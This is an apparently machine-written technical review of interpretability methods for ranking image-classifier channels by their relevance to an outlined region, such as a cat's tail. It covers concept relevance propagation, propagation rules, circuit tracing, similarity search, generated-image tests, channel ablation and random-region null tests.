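Relevance methods start from the score for one class, such as "Birman", and work backwards, dividing it among the channels and pixels that produced it. They then rank the channels by how much of the score each one receives within the marked region. The activation scores, the ECR and the fitted weights describe how channels respond to the tail, but they don't use the class score.

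The best-known method of this kind is concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues developed in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2023). CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique that produces a single heat map for each prediction.

### Dividing a class score among channels and pixels

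In the forward pass, unit $i$ of one layer contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$ of the next, where $a_i$ is its activation and $w_{ij}$ a learned weight. The contributions to unit $j$ add up to $z_j$. Relevance, written $\rho$ here, travels in the opposite direction. It starts as the score of the chosen class, with zero for every other class, and each unit passes its relevance back in proportion to the contributions it received:

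$$\rho_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\rho_j, \qquad \rho_i = \sum_j \rho_{i\leftarrow j}$$

The proportions for each unit add up to 1, so the total stays the same from layer to layer:

$$\sum_i \rho_i = \sum_j\sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\rho_j = \sum_j \rho_j$$

This is the conservation property. When units also add learned constants, some of the relevance goes to those constants instead of the pixels.

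To get a heat map for channel $c$, CRP sets the relevance of every other channel in the same layer to zero and continues propagating relevance back to the input. This gives each pixel $p$ a relevance $\rho_p^{(c)}$. The channel's score is the sum over the marked region $R$, $\sum_{p\in R}\rho_p^{(c)}$, and sorting the channels by score gives the ranking.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, one on the tail and one on the sofa, and there are two channels with one cell each.

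| | Channel A | Channel B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution from the tail pixel | 4 | 1 |
| Contribution from the sofa pixel | 1 | 1 |
| Activation | 5 | 2 |
| Classifier weight for "Birman" | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Relevance | 1 | 3 |
| Relevance from the tail pixel | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Channel A is more active, and more of its activation comes from the tail, but channel B ranks first because the classifier gives it more weight. The relevance of the two pixels adds up to 4, the "Birman" score. A rival breed with weights of 1 and −0.5 also scores 4, but the relevance from the tail is then 4 for channel A and −0.5 for channel B, so the order reverses.

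When a network ends in pooling and a linear classifier, the relevance of a final-layer channel is its term in the class score, so removing the channel lowers the score by that amount. In earlier layers, a channel's relevance can differ from the drop in score, because removing the channel may switch later units on or off, and relevance is calculated only from the original forward pass.

CRP needs a separate backward calculation for each channel. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) produces the same kind of table from one backward pass and one forward pass per region. The forward pass starts with 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and computes the share of each unit's evidence that comes from the region. Multiplying this share by the unit's relevance gives its regional score. In the example, the shares are 4/5 for channel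 A and 1/2 for channel B.

### Relevance rankings for parts of an image

Achtibat and colleagues applied the regional ranking to a photograph that VGG-16, an older convolutional network, had to recognise as a "safe". The ordinary heat map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the image had a watermark. They ranked the channels of a deep layer by their relevance inside this band. They then looked at the images in which each top channel was most relevant, and concluded that the network used these channels to detect white strokes in written characters.

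They then set the 20 highest-ranked channels to zero one after another and recorded the network's confidence. The watermark channels helped the prediction but weren't decisive. This tests the ranking directly, but it used a single image and removed only the selected channels, so it doesn't show how much better the ranking is than an arbitrary choice.

A search for other uses of one of these channels, number 361, found similar watermarks in classes such as "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". The channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Although the outlined watermark was enough to find the channel, it didn't show everything the network uses the channel for.

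Achtibat and colleagues also ranked channels separately for each small patch of an image to make what they call a concept atlas. For a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, the channels they named "red spot" and "black eyes" ranked highest at the head, as did two "dots" channels across most of the upper body. The "red spot" channel also came second in part of the tail, which has a red stripe. A user who outlined that part of the tail would find a colour channel near the top of the list.

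The names are the researchers' own interpretation of example images. *LLEXICORP* (2025), a later method, is meant to make this step easier for non-experts. It builds its explanations on the relevant channels, scores and heat maps that CRP produces.

Gibaru and Nyiri tested regional rankings on many more images, 200 photographs of cats and dogs from the Pets collection. They divided each photograph into head, body and background and traced VGG-16's score for the predicted class. The head covered a median of 21 per cent of the image but carried a median of 42 per cent of the score, while the medians for the body were 26 and 22 per cent. Half of the head's evidence passed through only 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer.

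Three of the ten leading channels for the head were also among the ten for the body. Two random sets of ten would share only 0.2 channels on average, so some channels carry evidence from the whole animal, but most of each list is specific to one part. Shu's Birman experiment lacks this comparison between regions, although the comparison here is only of the lists, not of the effect of removing the channels.

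On average, the ten leading head channels drew 76 per cent of their evidence from the head. In every photograph, their share was higher than the head's share of all pixel relevance, which had a median of 51 per cent. The selection explains some of the difference, because ranking channels by the evidence they carry from the head favours those that get most of their evidence there. Gibaru and Nyiri caution that these shares are not a causal test of the units.

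The evidence that CRP helps people comes from a study of complete explanations. Achtibat and colleagues trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. They asked 25 participants per explanation method whether the border had affected a prediction. Participants shown CRP heat maps and example images were right 89.1 per cent of the time when the border had affected the prediction and 72.6 per cent when it hadn't. Those shown Grad-CAM, the next best method, were right 74.9 and 52.6 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

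Participants also rated CRP the least clear of the five methods. They knew which artefact to look for, and only the CRP group saw example images, so the examples may account for much of CRP's advantage. The study didn't test whether ranking channels by their relevance within a region identifies the right ones.

### Responding to a region and contributing to a class

Achtibat and colleagues also compared four channels of VGG-16 that all respond to buttons. On a photograph of a remote control, the four had partly similar activation maps, but their relevance to the class "remote control" differed. The two channels for round buttons had mostly positive relevance, a channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. On a laptop, the pattern was almost the opposite. The fourth channel was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard".

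If a user outlined the buttons on the remote control, an activation ranking could reasonably put all four channels near the top. A relevance ranking for "remote control" would keep only two of them there. The activation ranking better shows what the network can detect in the region, while the relevance ranking better shows what supports this prediction.

The difference matters for the Birman's tail, because the network may recognise the breed mainly by its face. A channel that detects tails perfectly would then have almost no relevance to "Birman". Another channel, perhaps one for long fur, would still rank first, and the user couldn't tell from the order alone that anything was wrong. The region's total relevance, as a fraction of the class score, is a better indication. If the tail accounts for 1 per cent of the score, the order of the channels within that 1 per cent isn't very informative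 about tails.

Relevance also misses channels whose activations the tail reduces to zero. A unit with zero activation contributes nothing to the next layer, so it receives no relevance, even if its inactivity affects the prediction. If the tail only weakens a channel that supports the class, the proportional rule gives the tail's pixels negative relevance, so these channels can be found at the bottom of the ranking.

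Achtibat and colleagues also measured how closely activation and relevance agree. In one channel of a ResNet, the correlation between the average activation and average relevance of individual cells was 0.111. For a single, strongly active neuron, it was 0.547. Activation is therefore an unreliable guide to relevance, but neither figure compares different channels, so we can't infer from them how much a ranking of channels by activation would differ from one by relevance.

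CRP can also rank channels by their response to the region. The user starts from the channel's own activation instead of a class score and traces it back to the pixels. In the two-pixel example, the tail then accounts for 4 units of channel A's activation and 1 of channel B's, so channel A ranks first whatever the class. Unlike the squared pixel values in the ECR, these values keep their signs and add up to the activation. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of map in a network that processes DNA sequences, and uses maps that start from the activation to describe what a unit detects regardless of the output.

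Computing both rankings for the same outline takes little extra work. A channel that ranks high based on its own activation but low based on the "Birman" score responds to the tail but contributes little to recognising the breed.

### Dependence on the propagation rule

The main objection to relevance is that conservation doesn't determine how to divide it among a unit's inputs. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 3 and −2, which sum to 1. The proportional rule passes back 3 and −2. A common alternative counts only positive contributions and passes back 1 and 0. Both rules conserve the total, but the proportional rule can produce very large values of opposite sign when contributions nearly cancel.

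Gibaru and Nyiri prove that several such rules are each the unique solution of an optimisation problem, once the user has chosen a reference for how relevance should flow. They note that the theory doesn't determine which reference to choose or guarantee that the result is faithful to the network. To compare the rules on VGG-16, they blurred small patches of photographs, once starting with the most relevant patches and once with the least relevant, and took the difference between the areas under the two curves. A higher score is better, and a random map scores about zero. The "activity-weighted" rule in the table also uses negative contributions, but relies on them less for more active units.

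| Rule | Share of the score left with the constants | Blurring score | Similarity to the map for the second-ranked class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 92% | 0.053 | 0.76 |
| Positive only | 16% | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| Activity-weighted | 10% | 0.419 | 1.00 |

The last column gives the rank correlation between the pixel maps for the network's top two classes. The two rules that do well on blurring rank the pixels almost identically for both classes, because the choice of class affects only the first backward step. This weakens the claim that relevance shows what matters to a particular class. The positive-only rule also can't give negative relevance when the class score is positive, so under that rule the keyboard channel could not have counted against "remote control".

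The similarity is between pixel maps, which add up all the channels, so channels near the output could still differ between classes, as the button channels did. Achtibat and colleagues also follow the usual recommendation to apply different rules in different parts of the network, which the comparison above doesn't cover. The regional results were also fairly stable when Gibaru and Nyiri switched from the positive-only to the activity-weighted rule. The number of channels carrying half of the head's evidence rose from 24 to 31, and the overlap between the head and body lists fell from three channels to two. But these two rules perform similarly on the other tests, so a comparison with a less similar rule would be more convincing.

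The choice of rule matters more in ConvNeXt networks, whose activations can be negative. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, a smaller relative of the network Shu used in most experiments, the positive-only rule lost 45 per cent of the class score in the median photograph. Another rule conserved the score but inflated the sum of absolute relevances to 21 times its size. Gibaru and Nyiri computed the regional rankings only for VGG-16, so the stability they found may not extend to ConvNeXt.

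### Following channels across layers

Relevance can also show how channels in different layers work together. With CRP, the user can pick the most relevant channel in one layer, trace its relevance back, and pick the most relevant channel below it. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) criticises this as a greedy search that often misses the most relevant combination. Suppose one channel has a relevance of 6, split evenly among three channels below it, and another has a relevance of 5, all of it from a single channel below. The greedy search starts with the first channel and ends with a pair whose relevance is 2, although the best pair has a relevance of 5. The paper instead scores combinations of channels from several layers jointly.

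*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, ICCV 2025) traces connections forwards and doesn't need a class score. It starts from a whole image and selects the channels whose activation on it ranks in the top 1 per cent across images. Each of these root channels starts a circuit, a set of connected channels in successive layers.

Two scores decide whether to connect a channel to one in the next layer. For the Neuron Sensitivity Score, they set the source channel to zero and measure how far the activation of the target channel falls, counting any rise as zero. Because a strong dependency can still link unrelated concepts, the Semantic Flow Score also compares the images that activate the two channels most:

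$$S_{SF} = \frac{|S_{\text{src}} \cap S_{\text{tgt}}|}{|S_{\text{src}}|}$$

Here $S_{\text{src}}$ and $S_{\text{tgt}}$ are the sets of top images for the source and target. If four of a source channel's ten top images are also among the target's, the score is 0.4. A connection has to pass a threshold on both scores, and the search continues from each new channel until it finds no more connections. For a picture of a scoreboard, this produced 17 circuits, including ones the researchers described as sky, flags and a clock.

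To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues removed every channel in them and compared the result with removing the same number of channels at random or from outside the circuits. The table gives the average class score, before conversion to a probability, over 100 ImageNet images.

| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Random channels removed | Channels outside circuits removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
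| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The circuits matter far more than random channels. But every circuit starts from an unusually active channel, so this test needs the same control for activation as the Birman ablation.

In a second test, on the last block of ResNet-50, Kwon and colleagues removed individual connections, starting with those that had the highest Neuron Sensitivity Scores. Performance fell steadily, but slightly less steeply than with an earlier method that uses gradients to build a single circuit. They also asked 33 people to rate the circuits, which averaged 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image and 4.0 for covering its different concepts. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the relevance score was lower because the circuits include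 background elements as well as the main subject.

Because the method doesn't depend on a class, it can find concepts that several classes share. One circuit captured a radiating pattern common to daisies and peacocks. But a whole image doesn't single out the concept the user means, so the method returns circuits for everything prominent in it. The user then has to identify the relevant one by looking at where each circuit's root channel is active.

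One could automate this choice by keeping only the root channels that are active mainly inside the outlined region, though Kwon and colleagues didn't test this. This approach would show which later channels depend on a tail channel, but it would still rank the starting channels by activation. The researchers also note that one concept may be spread over several circuits, so keeping only the best match could leave out part of the network's response to the tail.

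## Checking a ranking without further labels

Checking a channel ranking against other photographs of tails normally requires outlining those tails too. Unlabelled photographs, images generated from a description, and a second model trained on captioned images can all replace these outlines, but the resulting tests support different claims about the top-ranked channels.

### Searching for similar regions

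*Interactive Visual Feature Search* (Ulrich and Fong, 2024) describes a tool that takes an outlined region and finds the regions of other photographs that a network represents most similarly. The tool shrinks the outline to a mask on the chosen layer's grid and multiplies every channel's activations by it. It crops the result to the region and flattens it into a query vector. It slides the same mask over every photograph in a collection, computes a vector at each position, and ranks the positions by cosine similarity to the query. With ResNet-50's activations computed in advance, searching 50,000 photographs took 0.26 seconds on average.

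Ulrich and Fong tried the tool on a network that diagnoses chest X-rays, using an X-ray of a patient with an enlarged heart. When they outlined the heart, X-rays of other patients with the condition tended to score higher than X-rays of patients without it. When they outlined the right lung in the same X-ray, the two groups had nearly the same distribution of scores. The lung is a good control because anything that affects the whole X-ray, such as its exposure, affects both queries. The comparison suggests that the network's diagnosis is correlated with the heart region, but it can't show that the diagnosis depends on the heart, because the search changes nothing in the network.

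These searches use every channel, so they don't test a ranking. To do that, the user can restrict the similarity to a set $S$ of top-ranked channels:

$$\mathrm{sim}_S = \frac{\sum_{k\in S}\sum_p q_k(p)\,d_k(p)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k\in S}\sum_p q_k(p)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k\in S}\sum_p d_k(p)^2}}$$

Here $q_k(p)$ and $d_k(p)$ are the masked activations of channel $k$ at cell $p$ in the query and in the candidate region. For the Birman, the user could search with the top 20 tail channels and count how many of the first 50 results show a tail. They should also search with 20 random channels and with the top 20 head channels, then shuffle all the results together before judging them. The random search will probably return some tails too, so the tail count is meaningful only when compared with the counts from the other two searches.

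Results that aren't tails are also useful. If the search returns dark ears and faces, the channels probably respond to dark fur, which may not be clear from the outline alone.

Two details of the method can distort the count. The sliding mask keeps its shape and direction, so a vertical tail three cells long will match a horizontal tail poorly. Averaging each channel over the region before comparing would avoid this. Strong channels also dominate the similarity, since a channel whose activations are ten times larger in both regions contributes a hundred times as much to the top sum. Dividing each channel by its typical activation fixes this.

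The choice of photographs also matters. In a search of wildlife photographs, Ulrich and Fong found that a patch of background scored above 0.7 only against photographs from the same camera location. A collection with other pictures of the same cat on the same sofa could therefore produce convincing matches based on the sofa rather than the cat.

A successful search also doesn't show that the network learned the concept in training. Ulrich and Fong searched for a human face using a network trained on PASS, a collection of images without people, and the search still found other faces. The top-ranked channels may similarly group tails by fur and shape. Ulrich and Fong call their tool qualitative and recommend combining it with quantitative analysis.

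### Generating images of the concept

After a search, the user still has to work out what the results have in common. The user can instead start with the concept's name, generate pictures of it with a text-to-image model, and measure whether the channel responds to them.

In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) checked whether networks respond sensibly to such pictures, using neurons in the output layers of four classifiers, where the correct label is known. For each neuron, they calculated the probability that a generated image activates it more than a randomly chosen ordinary photograph does. This probability was 0.98 to 0.99 for images of the correct class and 0.44 to 0.49 for images of random classes, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

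Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use generated images to test descriptions of neurons in the layer before the output. Their method has three steps:

1. **Select.** Keep neurons with a clear preference, meaning that the 99th percentile of their activations is more than ten times the median. Collect the 20 images that activate each one most.
2. **Hypothesize.** Crop these images to the most active area, group similar crops, and use CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, to choose two descriptions for each group.
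3. **Verify.** Generate images from each description and calculate the activation rate, the share of them that activate the neuron above a threshold. Only the top 1 per cent of ordinary images exceed this threshold.

For one neuron in ResNet-18, the description "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 98 per cent and "small round beards" had 26 per cent. Ji and colleagues take the low rate as a sign that the second description may be wrong. But it is far above the 1 per cent for ordinary images, perhaps because some of the generated animals with beards also have curly coats. A closely related description is therefore a better comparison than ordinary photographs.

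The next table gives average activation rates for ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect and WWW are earlier methods that also use CLIP to match neurons with words.

| Method | Average activation rate |
| --- | --- |
| WWW | 50.23% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.91% |
| New method without the third step | 72.87% |
| Full new method | 86.29% |

Part of the full method's lead comes from its last step, which necessarily raises the result by discarding descriptions with a below-average activation rate before averaging the rest. The 72.87 per cent figure is a fairer comparison, although the first step may still favour neurons that are easier to describe.

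The score also depends on the threshold. CLIP-Dissect scores 0.95 on Kopf and colleagues' measure for the same layer of ResNet-50, which looks much better than 57.91 per cent. The two evaluations use different word lists, but an image can easily rank above most ordinary photographs without reaching the top 1 per cent.

Someone testing a tail ranking already has a description and needs only the third step. However, a picture of a cat's tail usually contains a cat, so a channel for whole cats will also pass the test. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) addresses a similar problem by asking a language model for pairs of captions that each include one concept and exclude a related one. For the tail, one caption could describe a cat with its tail raised and the other a cat sitting on its tail. With invented numbers, a whole-cat channel might have an activation rate of 90 per cent for both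 captions, while a tail channel has 80 per cent for the first and 10 per cent for the second, so the difference between the two rates distinguishes the channels. The pictures need checking before comparing the rates, because the image model may draw a tail where the caption excludes one.

Averaging each channel over its grid, as Kopf and colleagues do, can also hide a response to a small part. A channel with an activation of 2 on three of 49 cells and 0 elsewhere averages only 0.12. Using the highest cell instead, or generating close-ups, would make a response to the tail easier to detect.

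The image generator can also cause a low activation rate. Ji and colleagues repeated their test on a network trained on satellite images, which look very different from the generated images. The average rate was 75.45 per cent, compared with 84.40 per cent for a network trained on ordinary scenes. Some outlined regions, such as an unusual kink in a tail, may be hard to describe or generate.

Passing the test shows that a channel responds to the described concept in images unrelated to the reference photograph. The channel may also respond to other concepts, since a channel that responds to both tails and car fronts would pass too.

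It also does not show that the channel matters to the classifier. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that removing channels highly selective for one class did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Ji and colleagues do give an example where a neuron's effect on the classifier matches what it responds to. Removing a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to cats' eyes mainly reduced accuracy on cat classes. But this is a single illustrated case, while Morcos and colleagues compared channels across whole layers.

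### Measuring a concept score as channels are removed

Removing channels can show what depends on them, but the measured output has to be specific to the concept. Shu measured the probability of "Birman", which could fall because the removed channels respond to the cat's face or coat rather than its tail. A score for "cat's tail" would be a more direct measure.

In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) obtain such a score from a classifier with no tail class. They use CLIP, which turns an image and a text into two vectors that point in similar directions if they match. Removing a channel from the classifier doesn't change the photograph, so CLIP's vector for it stays the same. They therefore train a small network, called a translator, to predict CLIP's image vector from the classifier's channels. For ResNet-50, the translator receives 3,840 channel averages from four layers and produces 512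 numbers. It can learn from unlabelled photographs because CLIP supplies the target.

If $z$ is the list of channel averages, $h$ the translator and $E(t)$ CLIP's vector for the text $t$, the concept score is

$$S_t = h(z)\cdot E(t)$$

Kuroki and Yamasaki then mask the channels of one layer in order of importance, replacing their averages one by one and recording the score each time. They stop after a fixed number, such as 20, because unimportant channels add noise. The result is the area under the curve of the fall in the score. With equal steps, this is approximately

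$$A_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(S_t^{(0)}-S_t^{(j)}\right)$$

where $S_t^{(j)}$ is the score after masking $j$ channels and $K$ is the number masked in total. The area rewards rankings that put influential channels first. If the score falls by 0.1 at the first of 20 channels and then stays level, the area is 0.1. If the same fall comes only at the last channel, the area is 0.005. This would help with the Birman ranking, where the published results leave the value of the very highest channels unclear.

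Kuroki and Yamasaki choose the masking order using the gradients of the concept score, so their order is bound to do well when judged by that score. To test a tail ranking, the user should keep the concept score but mask channels in the ranking's order, fixed beforehand.

They also use the area to measure how much a concept contributes to a class probability. ResNet-50 misclassified a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue songbird, as a goldfinch. Masking the channels for "yellow" raised the probability of "indigo bunting", so the concept's contribution to that class was large and negative. Hiding the yellow parts of the photograph then corrected the prediction.

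For questions about a part, the main advantage is that the user can score two parts after the same removal. In this invented example, each number is the average drop in a score, in standard deviations of that score across unlabelled cat photographs.

| Channels masked | Fall in "tail" score | Fall in "face" score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 20 for the tail | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Top 20 for the face | 0.5 | 1.1 |

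Both removals might lower the probability of "Birman" by the same amount, but the concept scores show that the two sets carry different information. If both rankings had simply found channels for cats, the two rows would be similar.

This conclusion is only as reliable as the scoring model. Kuroki and Yamasaki report that CLIP tends to follow prominent features of an image and has difficulty with finer concepts, so a "tail" score may largely measure whether the image contains a cat. The translator also adds errors. It may ignore a channel that responds to tails, or predict "tail" from the face because cats usually have both.

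Their results for locating concepts suggest that parts are indeed harder. They used the gradients of the concept score to draw a map of each concept in ResNet-50, then rated its accuracy from 0 for a random region to 1 for a perfect one. Only 18.5 per cent of the maps for parts scored above 0.5, compared with 43.6 per cent for objects. These figures use the best of four maps for each concept, chosen with the true mask. With the map that the method ranks first, they fall to 11.0 and 29.9 per cent. A poor map is a reason to check the concept score before relying on it, though the score may still be good.

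One check is to compare the "tail" scores of cat photographs with and without a visible tail, which requires a yes-or-no label for each photograph. If the two groups score about the same with all channels intact, a drop in score after masking is weak evidence about tails. A small drop is also ambiguous, because the translator still receives the other layers' channels, which may contain the same information.

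### Replacing a channel with zero or its mean

Setting a channel to zero removes information, but it can also give later layers an input they never received in training. If a channel's value is between 1.5 and 2.5 on every training photograph, for example, the later layers' response to a zero is unpredictable. Removing hundreds of channels at once creates a combination that no photograph would produce. Some of the damage may then come from this unfamiliar combination rather than from losing information about the tail. A linear classifier only adds up the remaining terms, but a translator with several layers can respond unpredictably even when the masked channels are in the classifier's last layer.

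The usual alternative to zeroing a channel is to replace it with its average over many images. *Circuit Breaking* (2023), a paper on removing behaviours from language models, argues that the mean is the best general estimate of a withheld value, while a zero can itself be a strong signal where zeros are unusual. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) adds that replacing a value with its mean removes only the information that varies between inputs.

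Whether a channel is set to zero or replaced with its mean can change which channel seems more important. With a linear classifier, setting channel $i$ to zero lowers the class score by $w_i\bar h_i$, while replacing it with its mean $m_i$ lowers it by $w_i(\bar h_i-m_i)$. Here are two invented channels, both with a weight of 0.5 for "Birman".

| Channel | Value on the Birman | Mean over all breeds | Fall with zero | Fall with mean |
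| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

Setting channel A to zero does more damage than setting channel B to zero, but channel A's value is nearly the same for every breed. Channel B's value is more specific to the Birman, and replacing values with the mean instead of zero ranks channel B first.

The result therefore depends on which images are averaged. A mean over Birman photographs alone would preserve most of what identifies the breed. A mean over photographs of cats with hidden tails would be more suitable for a question about tails, because the replacement would remove mainly what a visible tail adds.

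Setting a channel to its mean sometimes does more damage than setting it to zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zeros too aggressive, but Morcos and colleagues found that means did more damage in image classifiers, so they used zeros in all their removal experiments. Means may have done more damage because their networks use ReLU, which makes zero a common value. For example, a channel that is 10 on 5 per cent of images and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.5, a value it never takes.

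Kuroki and Yamasaki instead use the average of all the channels in the layer for the same image. That average can be unusually high for a channel whose activation is normally low, so using it doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar states.

Another option is to copy the channel's activations from a different photograph, which guarantees realistic values for each channel but not for the combination. Since no replacement is neutral in every network, it is safest to repeat the test with at least two replacements. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, runs its main experiments on language models with both zeros and means.

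### A test with random regions and redrawn outlines

The Birman experiment does not compare the tail with other regions of the reference photograph. Repeating the ranking and the removal for many random regions would provide that comparison. The results would form a null distribution, which is the range of results expected from regions with no special connection to the tail.

The random regions should have the same area as the tail, because a larger region would contain more of an inversion's energy by chance. Kuroki and Yamasaki similarly show that a random map overlaps a large mask better than a small one. Giving the regions the tail's long, narrow shape as well makes the comparison closer.

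The full procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the ranking method and the number of channels to remove, compute the ranking, and keep it fixed. Leave the reference photograph out of the test set.
2. Choose the output to measure and the replacement value before looking at any results.
3. Remove the top-ranked channels on the test photographs and record the average change.
4. Repeat with at least 99 random regions of equal area, some on the animal and some on the background. Avoid regions that overlap the tail.
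5. Repeat with about 20 altered outlines of the tail. Shift some by a few pixels and redraw others by hand.
6. Report the original result, both null distributions and the spread across the altered outlines.

If $b$ of $N$ random regions do at least as much damage as the tail, the estimated probability of such a result by chance is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

Adding 1 counts the tail itself as one of the regions, so 99 random regions can't give a value below 0.01.

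Here is how the results might look, using invented numbers. The user removes the top 50 of 1,024 channels on 200 unlabelled cat photographs and measures the fall in the "tail" score, again in standard deviations. The ranges for random regions cover the middle 95 per cent of results, and those for altered outlines run from the lowest result to the highest.

| Region used for the ranking | Replaced by means | Replaced by zeros |
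| --- | --- | --- |
| Original tail outline | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| 20 altered tail outlines | median 1.05, range 0.75–1.30 | median 1.40, range 1.00–1.70 |
| 99 random regions on the cat | median 0.70, range 0.40–1.10 | median 1.20, range 0.75–1.65 |
| 99 random regions on the background | median 0.25, range 0.05–0.55 | median 0.60, range 0.25–1.00 |

With either replacement, no background region does as much damage as the original outline, so $p$ is 0.01. The ranking has therefore found channels connected with the cat. To find out whether they are more closely connected with the tail, the user has to compare them with the regions on the cat. Suppose one of these 99 regions reaches 1.20 with means, giving $p=0.02$, and six reach 1.55 with zeros, giving $p=0.07$. The evidence for the tail is then fairly good with means and weaker with zeros. Reporting only the result with means would make the evidence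 look stronger than it is.

The altered outlines weaken the evidence further. Suppose that, with means, four regions on the cat reach the median result of 1.05, which makes $p$ 0.05 for a typical redrawing. The lowest result, 0.75, is close to what an arbitrary part of the cat would give. The original outline gave a somewhat high result by luck, so the user should report the whole range.

Comparing the lists of channels also helps. If an altered outline shares 38 of its top 50 channels with the original, the ranking is fairly stable, since two random lists would share only two or three. If the list is stable but the damage varies widely, that suggests a few influential channels are moving in and out of the top 50. If the list changes but the damage doesn't, many channels probably contain the same information, and no single one is likely to matter much.

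A coarse grid limits the number of possible random regions. A straight strip of three cells fits into a 7 by 7 grid in only 70 ways, including the tail's own position, and many of these strips overlap. The inversion-based ranking allows finer shifts because it works with pixels, but shifting a region by two pixels will barely change its ranking. The 99 regions therefore provide less information than 99 independent ones would, and a difference as small as 0.02 versus 0.05 shouldn't be treated as decisive.
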